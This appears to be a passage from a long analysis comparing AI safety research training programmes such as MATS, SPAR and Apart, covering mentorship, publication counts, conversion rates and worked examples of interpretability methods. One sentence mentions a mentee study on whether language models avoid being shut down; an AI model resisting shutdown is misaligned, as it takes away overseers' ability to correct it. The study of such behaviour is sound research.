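The labels are only a rough guide. One project labelled as interpretability was about how AI agents behave when left to themselves, and its short description did not mention looking inside them. The proposal for another was to reward an "investigator" model for what it could trigger in a second model's activations, but its only label was alignment. An applicant who filtered the list by the interpretability label would have missed it.

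Judging by their titles, at least 14 of SPAR's 43 projects in spring 2025, about a third, were about interpretability. Over the next year the number of interpretability projects rose slightly, but their share fell by more than half as SPAR became far larger, adding many projects on policy and security and, in 2026, on biosecurity.

Poncini's 2026 project shows how much of the thinking a mentor can do before the mentees arrive. It started from earlier work with small transformers that researchers had trained on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process that produces symbols according to a state nobody sees. Suppose that the process is equally likely to be in state A, which produces a 1 80% of the time, or state B, which produces a 1 30% of the time. After seeing a 1, a perfect observer would update the probability of A to

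P(A) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

Small transformers develop activations that encode such probabilities. The project's question was whether a prompt alone could produce the same structure in a full-sized language model. Mentees could test this with linear probes, but few beginners would have thought of the question.

Other mentors proposed questions that built on an earlier round. Georg Lange's previous SPAR team had built agents that explain individual features inside a language model. His new project would extend these agents to whole circuits, starting from graphs with thousands of nodes. The mentor continues the research with new mentees, which is harder at AI Safety Camp if a lead runs only one project.

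The mentors on the 19 labelled projects ranged from Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor, to six people who listed themselves only as independent. Independent researchers may be excellent mentors and may have more time, but an applicant can't judge them by their employer, so it helps to read something they have written and ask how many people they have supervised.

### Who does the research

In principle, the mentor chooses the question and gives advice while the mentees run the experiments, but mentors can do much more. The mentor is the first author of two of the three public write-ups BASIS listed from the first round. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work, and a supervisor is usually listed last.

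One of those two is about interpretability. Erik Jenner, then at Berkeley, supervised a literature review on abstractions of computations. In June 2023, he and his co-authors published a comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstraction and related methods, all of which test whether an explanation of a model is right.

Suppose that a team believes an attention head passes on only whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. For causal scrubbing, the team would replace the head's output for "The keys" with its output for "The dogs". Both subjects are plural, so if the explanation is right, the model should choose the verb as well as before. In the Colosseum experiment, by contrast, the researcher made a swap in the hope of changing the answer. If the model normally picks the right verb 96% of the time, guessing would get 50%, and the swap reduces the score to 91%, then the share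 of performance that survives is

(91 − 50) / (96 − 50) = 41 / 46 ≈ 0.89

To test an explanation with causal abstraction, the team would write it as a small program and change the program's "plural" setting to "singular". It would then make the matching change inside the model and check whether both now choose a singular verb. Comparing such methods takes little computing power, which suits a student project, but somebody has to know several technical literatures well. That may be why the mentor led the writing.

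The third write-up, on whether language models avoid being shut down, has the reverse order, with the mentees, Simon Lermen and Teun van der Weij, first and their mentor, Leon Lang, last. This suggests that the mentees probably did most of the work. Lermen was himself a SPAR mentor by spring 2025.

The spring 2025 projects also varied in how much they left to each mentee. Stefan Heimersheim, who co-wrote the guide to activation patching, supervised three projects with seven mentees in all. In one of them, he worked with Galvin Khara and Luca Baroni to study whether language models need LayerNorm.

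LayerNorm rescales the residual stream before a layer reads it. It subtracts the average from each number and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the numbers are. Suppose the stream holds 4, 2, −2 and −4. The average is 0 and the standard deviation is about 3.16, so the first number reaches the next layer as 4 / 3.16, or 1.26. Now another head adds 6 to the second number and subtracts 6 from the third. The first number is still 4, but the standard deviation has doubled to 6.32, so the next layer receives only 0.63.

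Through LayerNorm, one attention head can halve another's apparent contribution without changing that head's output. Contributions are then no longer simple to add up, which is part of what makes transformers convenient to study, so a model that worked without LayerNorm would be easier to interpret. The obvious test is to remove LayerNorm, retrain the model a little and measure how much worse its predictions become. Two mentees can share this work, and the result is useful whether or not the predictions get much worse.

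A single mentee gets more of the mentor's attention but may have to do nearly all the daily work alone. Oliver Chen, who was also on a second SPAR team, was the only mentee on Jason Gross's compact proofs project. The project uses an understanding of a model to prove how well it performs. If a model picks the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, one could prove its accuracy by running it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. A researcher who understands how the model works should be able to write a much shorter proof, so the length of the proof is a measure of understanding.

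Authorship and project lists don't record who wrote the code or designed each experiment. SPAR could fix this by asking that the final report include two sentences on each person's contribution. Those sentences would be very useful to an employer reading a paper that has a well-known mentor's name on it.

The number of papers is also uncertain. SPAR's *Connecting rising talent with expertise to tackle risks from AI* claims that most projects lead to papers or preprints with mentees as co-authors, but it gives no count, and anyone can post a preprint without review. According to the Demo Day page for May 2025, projects from that spring had already been accepted at conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. This was almost certainly untrue of NeurIPS, because its 2025 paper deadline fell a few days after the event. Topaz and colleagues attributed the acceptances to previous rounds, which is more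 plausible.

### How many people stay to the end

SPAR's headline figures count the people who start, and it has not published a conversion rate. The best evidence on dropout comes from a similar programme, the Summer of Open AI Research, which EleutherAI ran in August 2025. EleutherAI is a research organisation that works in the open with volunteers, many of whom join through its chat server. It organised the programme at short notice with no budget. It expected about 100 applications and received more than 500. It accepted 142 people for 12 projects led by researchers from EleutherAI, Cohere, Apart and elsewhere.

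Two projects stopped after the first week. The other ten lasted to the end, when 99 participants, 70% of those accepted, were still active. EleutherAI considered this retention rate surprisingly good and expected a lower one in 2026.

The two failed projects may account for much of the loss. If the 142 people were evenly divided, each project had about 12, and the two that stopped would have lost 24 of the 43 who left. The other ten would then have kept 99 of 118 people, or 84%. This is only an estimate, since teams may have differed in size and some people may have moved to another project. But it suggests that organisers should check after the first week whether each mentor is still meeting the team, and have another project ready for people whose own has stopped.

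Even if each member of a three-person team had an 84% chance of staying, independently of the others, the team would have about a 40% chance of losing at least one person. SPAR's projects last three months, which gives mentees longer to drop out, but those who have won a place on a particular project may be more committed to it. A mentor with three mentees should therefore choose a main experiment that two people can finish.

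By the time of its 2026 retrospective, EleutherAI's event had led to at least four workshop papers, including one on using a model's internal activity to reduce false statements. These papers had 27 authors in total. Even if all 27 were participants, they would make up only about a quarter of the 99 who finished, though more papers were under review. Many authors had kept working for months after the event ended.

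## Comparing the research with that of full-time residencies

MATS gives newcomers a mentor, as SPAR does, but its fellows work full time, mostly in a shared office, and many stay for most of a year. They publish far more per person than people who come through hackathons or part-time programmes. Much of that difference comes from the extra hours they work, and MATS also chooses its fellows from a much stronger pool of applicants, so the raw totals are weak evidence of which format works better.

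### How MATS works

The main MATS programme usually lasts 12 weeks at 40 hours a week. The cohort that began on 28 September 2026, the first since MATS moved to three cohorts a year, lasts only 10 weeks. MATS has scheduled 12 weeks for the next cohort, in January 2027. Fellows settle on a project with their mentor in the early weeks, write a research plan and present a poster at the end. MATS told applicants in January 2026 that fellows share an office, meals and housing with the rest of their cohort.

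Most of the experimental-track mentors whose terms MATS describes offer a weekly meeting, typically an hour long, and answer messages in between. That makes about 12 hours of meetings for 480 hours of work. Each fellow also has a research manager, who checks on progress, helps with stalled projects and advises on submitting papers.

About 75% of MATS fellows go on to an extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS also reports accepting roughly 80% of those who apply for the extension, so nearly everyone must apply. If three quarters of a cohort stay for six months at 40 hours a week, the extension adds an average of 780 hours per fellow, bringing the total to 1,260. The extension would then make up 62% of the total, close to MATS's own estimate of 60%.

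### How much of the work is interpretability

| Cohort | Interpretability share | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 52% | Fellows' final presentations |
| Winter 2024–25 | 18 of 77 (23%) | Fellows whose mentor was in the interpretability track |
| Summer 2026 | 8 of 34 (24%) | Mentors' streams for experimental research, without Neel Nanda's |

After the winter of 2023–24, MATS planned to reduce the dominance of interpretability, and it did. A year later, 28% of the researchers who applied to be mentors worked on interpretability, but only 18% of those MATS accepted did. But the fall from 52% to 23% probably exaggerates the change, because a presentation can feature interpretability even if the fellow's mentor works on something else.

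The summer 2026 figure comes from MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, one of several unsigned analyses that draw on the programme's internal records. It counts streams, which differ in size, rather than fellows, and it leaves out policy and theory, so a quarter is a rough guess at the share of current fellows working on interpretability. Anyone who wants MATS's record in interpretability alone has to sort its papers by hand, as with Apart's.

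### What MATS fellows have published

In 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 68% had published alignment research during or after the programme. The most common type of publication was a post on the forum LessWrong (45%), which may be good research but isn't formally reviewed. Alumni who have published are probably more willing to answer such a survey. If the 85 or so who didn't reply had published at half the rate, the figure for all alumni would be about 50%.

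MATS also reports that 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Only 68% had published, so the 78% presumably refers to those people, or about 38 of the 72. "Possibly" is also a weak claim. Only 8% said MATS had made their publication much better.

Newer figures come from the same set of analyses, which MATS (2026) dates to 10 May. They warrant some caution because the analyses are unsigned and one page mentions 584 entries, while its table adds up to 382. The table below, based on MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, gives the number of fellows with at least one paper. Fellows who took part more than once appear only in their latest cohort.

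| Cohort | Main programme only | Stayed for the extension | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) | 65% |
| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) | 76% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) | 77% |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) | 59% |
| Winter 2026 | 12 of 87 (14%) | Too early | 14% |

The analysis doesn't separate conference papers from preprints. The best source for that distinction is a survey from the third quarter of 2025, in which MATS asked alumni about papers at top conferences. Of the 43 respondents whose latest cohort fell between summer 2023 and summer 2024, 34 reported a publication of some kind and 20 (47%) reported a paper at a top conference. Because alumni chose whether to answer, the results should be read as an upper bound, according to the analysis.

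In the winter of 2023–24, mentors judged that 77% of the fellows they assessed could write a first-author paper for a top conference. More than two years later, only 65% of that winter's cohort had a paper of any kind.

In interpretability, Nanda counted more than 30 MATS papers from about 50 junior researchers he had mentored over three years, and 15 of those papers were at top conferences. He is one of the programme's most experienced mentors, so this rate is not typical.

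### Two influential interpretability papers

Sparse autoencoders, which several of the hackathon and part-time projects used, owe a good deal to a paper with a MATS fellow as its first author. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, wanted units that were easier to read than neurons. They trained their autoencoder to reduce the sum of two costs:

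loss = reconstruction error + α × (sum of the feature strengths)

The number α sets how heavily the loss penalises feature strengths. Suppose α is 0.1. If two features with strengths 3 and 1 leave an error of 0.5, the loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × (3 + 1) = 0.9. If six features whose strengths add up to 9 leave an error of 0.1, the loss is 0.1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.0. Training therefore favours the two-feature description, even though it is less exact.

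The resulting features scored higher on an automated measure of interpretability than the units other methods found. They also allowed a finer account of how a model picks the recipient in sentences like the one about Mary and John. MATS's list of papers includes the one by Cunningham and colleagues, with Hoagy Cunningham as the fellow. But the paper's title page also names EleutherAI, Apollo Research and a group in Bristol, and each could fairly count it too. The version published at ICLR in 2024 has Huben as first author, so an evaluator who matches papers by first author could count it twice.

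In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues studied how many neurons a model uses to represent a given feature, such as whether a text is in French. An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer, but they limited each probe to k neurons and varied k. If a probe with k = 1 works nearly as well as one with k = 50, a single neuron carries most of the information. If accuracy keeps rising with k, the information is spread across neurons. They found that early layers tend to represent features with combinations of neurons, while middle layers have some neurons that seem to represent only a single, more abstract feature. MATS's page for the paper lists 331 citations.

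Later MATS fellows have found limits to sparse autoencoders. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues moved features from one autoencoder into another and showed that an autoencoder's list of features is incomplete. They then trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first, which split them into smaller parts. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into parts such as "scientist" and "Germany". Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders improve probes when data are scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or different from the training data, and found no consistent advantage over simpler methods. Both papers rightly count towards MATS's total too, since showing that a popular method falls short is useful research.

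### Making the comparison fair

An evaluator first has to choose a measure. Someone deciding which programme to join will care most about papers per participant, because it best approximates their own chance of publishing. A funder may prefer papers per hour of work, since one full-time place takes as much time as many weekend places. Citations per paper partly measure influence but don't reflect how many people tried and failed.

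Forum posts, workshop papers and conference papers need separate counts, because a programme's publication rate depends on which of them it includes. For example, MATS reports that about 75% of the 36 fellows who began its extension in April 2024 published in some form, including blog posts and code. Its figures for peer-reviewed work conflict. In one place it says that 57% of those who published had work accepted at a conference, which would be 43% of the cohort. In another it says that 57% of the whole cohort published a peer-reviewed paper. The follow-up survey reached only 18 people.

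Papers take time to write and longer to review, so cohorts should have about two years before anyone compares them. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives the same publication rates as the table above and warns that the winter 2026 figure is low mostly because those fellows had had only six months to publish. Citations take even longer to accumulate. Fellows who finished the 2024 extension after the winter cohort averaged 46 citations each, while those from the summer 2025 extension averaged eight.

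MATS's public totals also change units from one announcement to the next.

| Announcement | People | Papers | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, for the ninth cohort | 450+ | 115+ on one preprint site | 5,200+ |
| Late 2025 | 446 | 150+ | 7,400+ |
| January 2026 | 500+ | 160+ | 7,800+ |
| June 2026 | 500+ | 200+ | 12,300+ |

MATS included only papers on a single preprint site in its first count but all papers in its second, so some of the apparent 30% rise must come from the new definition. The citation total that MATS (2026) gave in June averages about 62 per paper, but a few famous papers raise that average. In January, MATS had an h-index of 40, meaning that 40 of its papers had at least 40 citations each, and the other 120 or so had no more than 40.

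Even a high citation count can mislead, since researchers also cite papers to criticise them. It helps to check who has reused the work. Apart's November 2024 hackathon and a 2025 AI Safety Camp team both relied on ready-made sparse autoencoders, which is good evidence that others found the technique useful. It is weaker evidence that the field needed MATS to get the technique, because researchers at Anthropic published very similar work within weeks of Cunningham and colleagues.

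### Apart and MATS, worked through

Apart had 22 peer-reviewed papers, over 5,000 participants and 105 fellows in November 2025. The MATS figures closest in date, from about a month later, are 150 papers and 446 fellows.

Hours are harder to estimate. A high estimate for Apart is about 119,000 hours, assuming that all 5,000 participants worked 17 hours, the average at its first hackathon, and adding 320 hours for each fellow. But participants produced only 485 reports. At three people per report, only about 1,460 participants would have finished a project. If the rest did almost nothing, and fellows worked 190 hours each, the total falls to about 45,000.

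For MATS, the high estimate is the 1,260 hours per fellow worked out above, or 562,000 hours in total. Earlier cohorts worked less. In the winter of 2023–24, the main programme took 400 hours, and 36 of the 63 fellows stayed for about 660 more hours. If every cohort had followed that pattern, the average would be about 780 hours per fellow and the total about 346,000.

| Unit | Apart | MATS |
|---|---|---|
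| Papers per 100 participants | 0.4 | 34 |
| Papers per 100 fellows | 21 | 34 |
| Papers per 10,000 hours | 1.9–4.9 | 2.7–4.3 |

MATS produces about 75 times as many papers per participant as Apart, mainly because this ratio compares a weekend at Apart with most of a year at MATS. Per fellow, the ratio is 1.6. Per hour, the two programmes' ranges overlap so much that either could be ahead.

These figures do not show that Apart is as productive as MATS. Apart's 22 papers have all passed some kind of peer review, though this may have been light for workshop papers, while MATS's 150 probably include unreviewed preprints. But many MATS papers have gone to top conferences, and a simple count gives them the same weight as short workshop papers. Both totals leave out the hours of outside co-authors, who may have done much of the work, and neither covers interpretability alone. The 17 hours come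 from one event with 15 participants, and some of Apart's fellows never entered a hackathon.

Recent growth also makes both programmes look less productive than they are. A better comparison would be based on what everyone who started in one year, such as 2023, had published two years later. It would also include the type of each paper and the person's position in the author list.

### Hours, supervision and selection

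There is a strong case that hours explain the difference in research output. Almost all fellows in MATS's 2024 extension felt they had only begun to build momentum during the ten-week main programme and were far from publishable results. If those 400 hours are too few for people who passed MATS's selection, a newcomer with 130 hours at AI Safety Camp will rarely finish a paper alone, although a team of four has 520 hours between them.

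The publication table fits this explanation. In the summer 2024 cohort, 94% of those who stayed for the extension had a paper, compared with 62% of those who left. But MATS decides who can stay, based on the mentor's endorsement and a blind review of the fellow's work. Of the 63 fellows in the previous cohort, 50 applied to stay and MATS turned down 14, so about half of those who left did so because MATS had judged their work to be weaker. Part of the 32-point gap must come from this selection.

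In the 2024 survey, 72% of alumni called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. The survey also found that 63% had met a research collaborator there. The mentors who provided less value generally had little time or experience. This last finding is the strongest evidence here that supervision matters, because it compares fellows within a single programme. However, sought-after mentors can also pick stronger fellows. In the winter of 2023–24, one mentor accepted 2.6% of applicants and another 33%.

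Mentors' hours can't explain much of the difference. A SPAR mentor with three mentees has between 40 minutes and over three hours a week for each, about as much as a MATS fellow gets. If supervision at MATS is better, the reason must be who the mentors are, what the research managers add, or the chance to ask somebody at the next desk. The high rating for peers supports the selection explanation as well as the supervision one, since fellows learn from one another partly because MATS selects capable people.

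MATS has become much more selective. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to a comment from inside the organisation in *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. For summer 2026, it made offers to about 120 of 2,200 applicants, or 5.5%. Many fellows would have done research anyway. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they would otherwise be doing, 37% named alignment research, most of them without a mentor.

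The unsigned analyses test in two ways how well an application predicts later success. Given one fellow who published and one who didn't, a prediction based on application data ranks the one who published higher about three times in four, compared with one in two by chance. That figure is probably too high, because the analyst tested the prediction on the same people used to fit it. For the two latest cohorts in the analysis, the most useful predictor was whether the person had published before. By contrast, MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that applications explain only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort.

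Selection may still matter a lot despite the second result, because everybody in the data had already got in. MATS turns away 19 applicants out of 20, and those who remain resemble one another, so the small differences between them are hard to predict. The result provides almost no evidence about the difference between a MATS fellow and an average hackathon participant, which is likely to be large.

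Time spent probably explains most of the gap between research from a weekend hackathon and research from a residency, and selection much of the rest. Good supervision surely helps, but nobody has measured by how much. MATS could find out more easily than anyone else. It put about 63 people on a waiting list for summer 2026, and those who never got a place must have been nearly as strong as the last ones admitted. If MATS compared the two groups' papers in 2028, it would get a far better estimate of what the programme adds than any alumni survey could give.

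Nanda's selection process allows a rough comparison, because its online phase ends with a two-week research sprint in pairs. In one round, he helped eight to ten people who didn't go on to the residency write papers based on their sprint projects. If about 24 people missed a place, as is usual, at least a third of them still produced a paper from a two-week project. They were strong applicants and had his help after the sprint, but they didn't have the residency's 12 weeks in person.

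### What short formats can do better

Short formats can cover many ideas in the working hours of one long project. About 70 people submitted work at Apart's November 2022 hackathon. At 17 hours each, they would have spent roughly 1,200 hours in total, slightly less than the average of 1,260 for a single MATS fellow. They made 25 attempts at 25 questions, and at least two of these became papers after months of further work. The event was unusually successful and had Nanda as a judge, so other organisers shouldn't expect the same results. Still, a funder who is unsure which questions are promising might reasonably fund 25 short attempts before funding several months of one person's time.

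Participants in hackathons and part-time programmes also lose less when a project fails. A weekend team that finds nothing has lost two days. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, by contrast, more than 60% of MATS fellows saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in the field, which gives them a reason to choose projects likely to yield a paper. Failed projects can still be useful to others. The AI Safety Camp team that got stuck on its crosscoder reported what had failed and suggested a smaller experiment, which can save the next group several weeks. Such results rarely appear in a count of papers, so organisers should publish the unsuccessful reports along with the winning ones and label them clearly so that people can find them.

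A paper count also leaves out the benefit to the company or research group that supplies a hackathon's software. Dozens of newcomers use the tool in a weekend, find its faults and sometimes build a test for it. How much these partners benefit is unclear, but an organiser could ask them six months later whether they had fixed a fault that a team reported or still used anything a team built.

Short formats also put less strain on the field's senior researchers. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and its *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* identifies a lack of people able to supervise juniors as the main constraint on AI safety organisations. In the winter of 2023–24, 95% of MATS mentors said that time spent on one more fellow would come out of their own projects. A hackathon needs an experienced researcher for a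 talk and some judging, and an AI Safety Camp project may not need one at all.

The formats also depend on each other. According to the introduction to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with MATS co-director Ryan Kidd, applicants in practice need some tangible research output to get into MATS. A hackathon report or a SPAR project can provide it. At least one fellow featured on MATS's website did research at SPAR first, though on AI hardware rather than interpretability. When such a person publishes during the residency, the paper counts towards MATS's total, and the programme where they learned to do research usually gets no credit.

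## Measuring how many participants become continuing researchers

Published figures for the share of participants who end up working in AI safety range from 0.6% to 80%. Much of that range comes from differences in counting. To calculate a conversion rate, an evaluator has to define the outcome, decide which participants to count, choose a date, trace everyone in the group, and estimate how many would have reached that outcome without the programme. An evaluator can easily make an honest mistake at any of these steps.

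### Deciding what counts as success

None of the main programmes publishes how many of its participants become continuing researchers, meaning people who still spend most of their working time on research at least a year after taking part. Each instead reports a measure that is broader or easier to collect.

According to AI Safety Camp's *Funding case* for its 11th edition, alumni had taken 43 jobs in AI safety and founded 10 organisations. An itemised list that AI Safety Camp gave donors includes the same 10 organisations, with at least 16 founders, and 41 other positions. Only 29 of the 41 are jobs, and the rest are seven internships, four scholars' places at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and one contract. The 43 "jobs" therefore almost certainly include some of these.

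The list also includes paid posts at the campaign group Pause AI, which are probably not research, and one job at OpenAI, although the organisers consider positions there harmful on balance. Someone who interned at one organisation and later joined another may appear twice. But the organisers list only the positions they know about and leave out many PhD students and independent researchers, some of whom must be continuing researchers.

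In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 49% of respondents were working or interning on alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS added these to get 78% in alignment work. That total counts an intern on a three-month contract the same as a permanent member of staff, and "independently" could mean a full-time grant or a few unpaid months between jobs. More recent MATS announcements count alumni who work "directly in AI safety/security", which need not be research.

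An evaluator can avoid most of this by asking each person how many hours a week they spend on research, who pays for it, and when they started. Readers can then apply a strict or loose definition of "continuing researcher".

### Fixing the group

Apart Research reported 30 placements at more than 20 organisations as of November 2025. Three groups could serve as the denominator.

| Group | People | Placements as a share |
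|---|---|---|
| Hackathon participants | Over 5,000 | 0.6% |
| People who submitted a report, at three per report | About 1,460 | 2% |
| Fellows | 105 | 29% |

The top two rows are the most relevant to somebody deciding whether to enter a hackathon, and the last row to somebody with a fellowship offer. But the 30 placements don't quite match any of the groups. Apart says that Sami Jawhar joined METR, which measures what AI systems can do, largely because of a hackathon project. If some of the 30 were never fellows, 29% is too high. The 0.6% is probably too low, because Apart has tracked few participants at its local sites, and organisers in Paris and at Georgia Tech have told it of several more career changes.

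The numerator and denominator should also come from the same date. Apart Research counted over 6,000 participants by early 2026. Dividing the November 2025 figure of 30 placements by that number would lower the conversion rate from 0.6% to 0.5%, even if nobody's career had changed. Ratios that use Apart's 485 reports or 22 papers have the same problem.

AI Safety Camp does not give a total number of participants alongside its count of 43 jobs. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp's organisers commissioned, used a total of 249 past participants. If that total stops at the 8th edition, as seems likely, adding the 159 people from the 9th gives 408. The 43 positions would then correspond to 10.5% of participants, and the 29 actual jobs to 7%. Both percentages assume that nobody held more than one of the positions.

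MATS has applied the same percentage to two different groups. In late 2025, it wrote that about 80% of its alumni worked in AI safety or security, just after giving its total as 446 fellows. In another announcement for the same cohort, it limited the 80% to alumni who had graduated before 2025. Roughly 175 fellows took part in the two 2025 cohorts, which leaves about 270 people in the narrower group. Eighty per cent is about 357 people in the full group and about 216 in the narrower one. The narrower group is the better one to use, because recent fellows have not had time to show whether they will stay.

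It is safest to calculate the rate from everyone who was offered a place, rather than only those who finished. People often drop out because they have lost interest or can't find the time, so leaving them out removes many of the failures from the calculation. EleutherAI's summer programme, for example, accepted 142 people and had 99 active at the end. If 20 of those 99 became continuing researchers, the rate would be 20% of finishers but 14% of those accepted.

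### Choosing a date

ARENA, whose tutorials many newcomers use, also runs an in-person course. Its impact report on the 2024 course relied mainly on a survey from the last day. A last-day survey is a good way to find out whether participants learned the material, liked the teaching and feel enthusiastic about research, but it is too early to show what they did next.

Six months is still too early to survey participants in a full-time residency. Most MATS fellows are still on their extension then, so a survey would count people whose research MATS is still supporting. This probably affected the 2024 survey a little, because it included the summer 2023 cohort, and some of those fellows could have been in their extension, or just out of it, when they replied.

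Waiting longer to check on participants introduces a different error, because more of what happens to them has nothing to do with the programme. The number of jobs in AI safety has grown quickly, so someone who found one three years after a hackathon may have done so because of that growth rather than the hackathon. Checking one year and two years after the programme is sensible, provided that every cohort is checked at the same intervals.

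### How quickly ordinary hackathon projects fade

Researchers have studied what happens after ordinary software hackathons in far more detail than what happens after AI safety events. They mostly follow the code, because participants store it on GitHub, a public site that records the date of every change. Nolte, Chounta and Herbsleb (2020), in *What Happens to All These Hackathon Projects?*, followed 592 projects from events held in the spring of 2018. About 54% of the teams had written down definite plans to continue, but the share that did continue depends on when it is measured. After the event, 35% changed their code at least once, 17% were still active by the sixth day, and about 4% were still active after five months.

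Other studies have had similar results.

| Study | Projects | Sign of continuing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 North American hackathons | All submitted projects | Any change after the event | 11.5% |
| The same hackathons | Only projects with public code | Any change after the event | 21.2% |
| Nolte and colleagues | 592 | Change more than five months later | About 4% |
| McIntosh and Hardin | Almost 12,000 | Any activity six months later | 7% |

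The two rates for the North American hackathons come from *The 2nd Workshop on Hacking and Making at Time-Bounded Events* (2019). They differ only in the denominator, because outsiders cannot see whether a team is still working on private code. In *Do Hackathon Projects Change the World?*, Wilson (2021) points out that McIntosh and Hardin did not look at the long-term effect on the participants in their study. In his experience, many people go to hackathons to meet others and learn rather than to start a project they will maintain.

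Figures on whether projects continue should not be used to forecast the results of interpretability hackathons, mainly because they don't measure whether participants become researchers. A participant can abandon the code after the weekend and still become a researcher, and a team can keep improving a tool for months while its members stay in their old jobs. Code can also be useful to others after its makers stop working on it. In *One-off Events?*, Mahmoud, Dey and colleagues (2022) examined 22,183 projects and found that about a third of the code written during the events was later copied exactly into other projects. Most of the makers did not know whether anyone had reused their work and had little intention of continuing it.

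Nolte and colleagues also looked at which projects lasted. Teams that won one of only a few prizes at a large event were more likely to keep working in the following days, but winning made no clear difference in the long run. Projects were more likely to last when team members had varied skills that suited the project and planned to find users or funding. Teams that worked intensely in the first week were less likely to last. These are associations, and keen teams may have differed in other ways, but they suggest that organisers can better judge who will continue by checking after a few months than by looking at prizes or early activity.

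Many people who attend a hackathon never meant to continue. *How to organize an in-person, online or hybrid hackathon* (2020) advises organisers to find out which participants are interested in continuing and concentrate their support on them. Asking on the sign-up form whether people want to move into research would also improve the measurement, because the organiser could later report one rate for those who said yes and another for everyone. The question has to come before the event because what people do afterwards tends to change how they remember their intentions.

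*HackRep* (Halmans, Paganini and colleagues, 2026) is a better source of data on research hackathons. It collects 100,356 hackathon projects from GitHub, with an average of three people and 36 hours each, much like an Apart event. Software classified 449 of them as scientific, though with a fair number of mistakes. The paper leaves it to others to find out whether scientific projects continue. Somebody could do this for interpretability by following Apart's entries in the same way.

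### Tracing everyone

The 72 people who answered MATS's 2024 survey were 46% of its alumni, which implies about 157 alumni in all and 85 who did not reply. The 78% who were doing alignment work come to 56 people. If none of the other 85 were doing such work, the true share would be as low as possible, and if all of them were, it would be as high as possible:

lowest share = 56 / 157 ≈ 36%

highest share = (56 + 85) / 157 = 141 / 157 ≈ 90%

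The survey alone cannot narrow this range, because its width always equals the share of people who didn't reply, here 54 percentage points. If the outcome includes only working or interning, and not independent research, about 35 respondents qualify and the range is 22% to 76%.

Both extremes are unlikely, because some of the alumni who didn't respond must have been doing research, but people who have left a field are less inclined to answer questions about it. MATS could narrow the range by picking 30 of the 85 at random and looking them up. If 15 of the 30 were in alignment work, the best estimate for all 85 would be about 42, and the overall share would be (56 + 42) / 157, or 62%, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way. A day spent searching for 30 people would therefore be more useful than getting another 30 volunteers to fill in the survey. In a comment under its 2024 results,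 MATS said it was looking up where each alumnus had ended up, so its later figure of 80% may come from such a search.

Response rates are often worse. Arb Research got replies from 24 of AI Safety Camp's 249 past participants. Of these, 17 (71%) worked in AI safety or had a side project in it, but the share of all 249 could be anywhere from 7% to 97%, depending on the 225 who didn't reply. MATS got 123 replies to its survey in the third quarter of 2025, from perhaps 28% of its alumni. An unsigned analysis on MATS's selection site breaks these replies down by cohort in a table that can't be right as it stands. It lists 94% of one group of 18 fellows at AI safety organisations and 100% at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models. The accompanying text gives 50–80% or more at safety organisations. The table isn't reliable enough to quote unless MATS corrects it or explains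 how the categories overlap.

BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on AI safety, tried to trace all 342 people it had offered a place on its 2022 alignment course, in which participants read papers and discussed them in groups. It checked each person's LinkedIn profile, website and blog posts, and added answers from a January 2024 survey, so people who didn't reply to the survey could still be counted. It found 123 people (36%) working more or less full time on AI safety, compared with 18 (5%) when it accepted them.

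Such a search finds researchers who post often more easily than those who work quietly inside a company or have common names. The outcome measured was "AI safety-motivated work", which also includes policy and administration. BlueDot's own staff did the searching and decided the doubtful cases, which could bias the results. A programme can reduce this bias by having two outsiders classify every profile separately, without knowing who attended, and publishing how often they disagreed.

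### People whom several programmes claim

Christopher Clay has compiled the largest set of records on what fellows did before and after their fellowships. His *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships, including MATS and Apart's Fellowship but also several in governance and journalism. Of the 647, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. About 80 had done one before and 72 had done one after, so about 13 had done both.

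Many people move between technical programmes. Clay found 13 people who had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and five between Apart and SPAR. MATS usually comes later in the sequence. Of its 218 alumni in the data, 33 had done another fellowship first and 15 did one afterwards. Exceptions include a MATS alumnus who reported in the 2024 survey that they were working on an interpretability project at AI Safety Camp.

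If one of these 13 people is now a researcher, SPAR and MATS can each truthfully list that person as a success, but a funder who adds the lists together will count the person twice. Suppose that several programmes claim 120 continuing researchers between them, and that 21.5% of the people listed appear on exactly two lists and the rest on one. The number of different people is then 120 / 1.215, or about 99, so the combined total is too high by about 21.

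Clay's nine fellowships are ones he thinks could lead straight to a job, so the overlap among short formats may be larger or smaller. Nobody has published a similar count of people who went from a hackathon to SPAR and then to AI Safety Camp. Each programme could ask its alumni for a dated list of all the programmes they had done. A funder could then count each person once and see which programme came first, though coming first doesn't prove that it mattered most.

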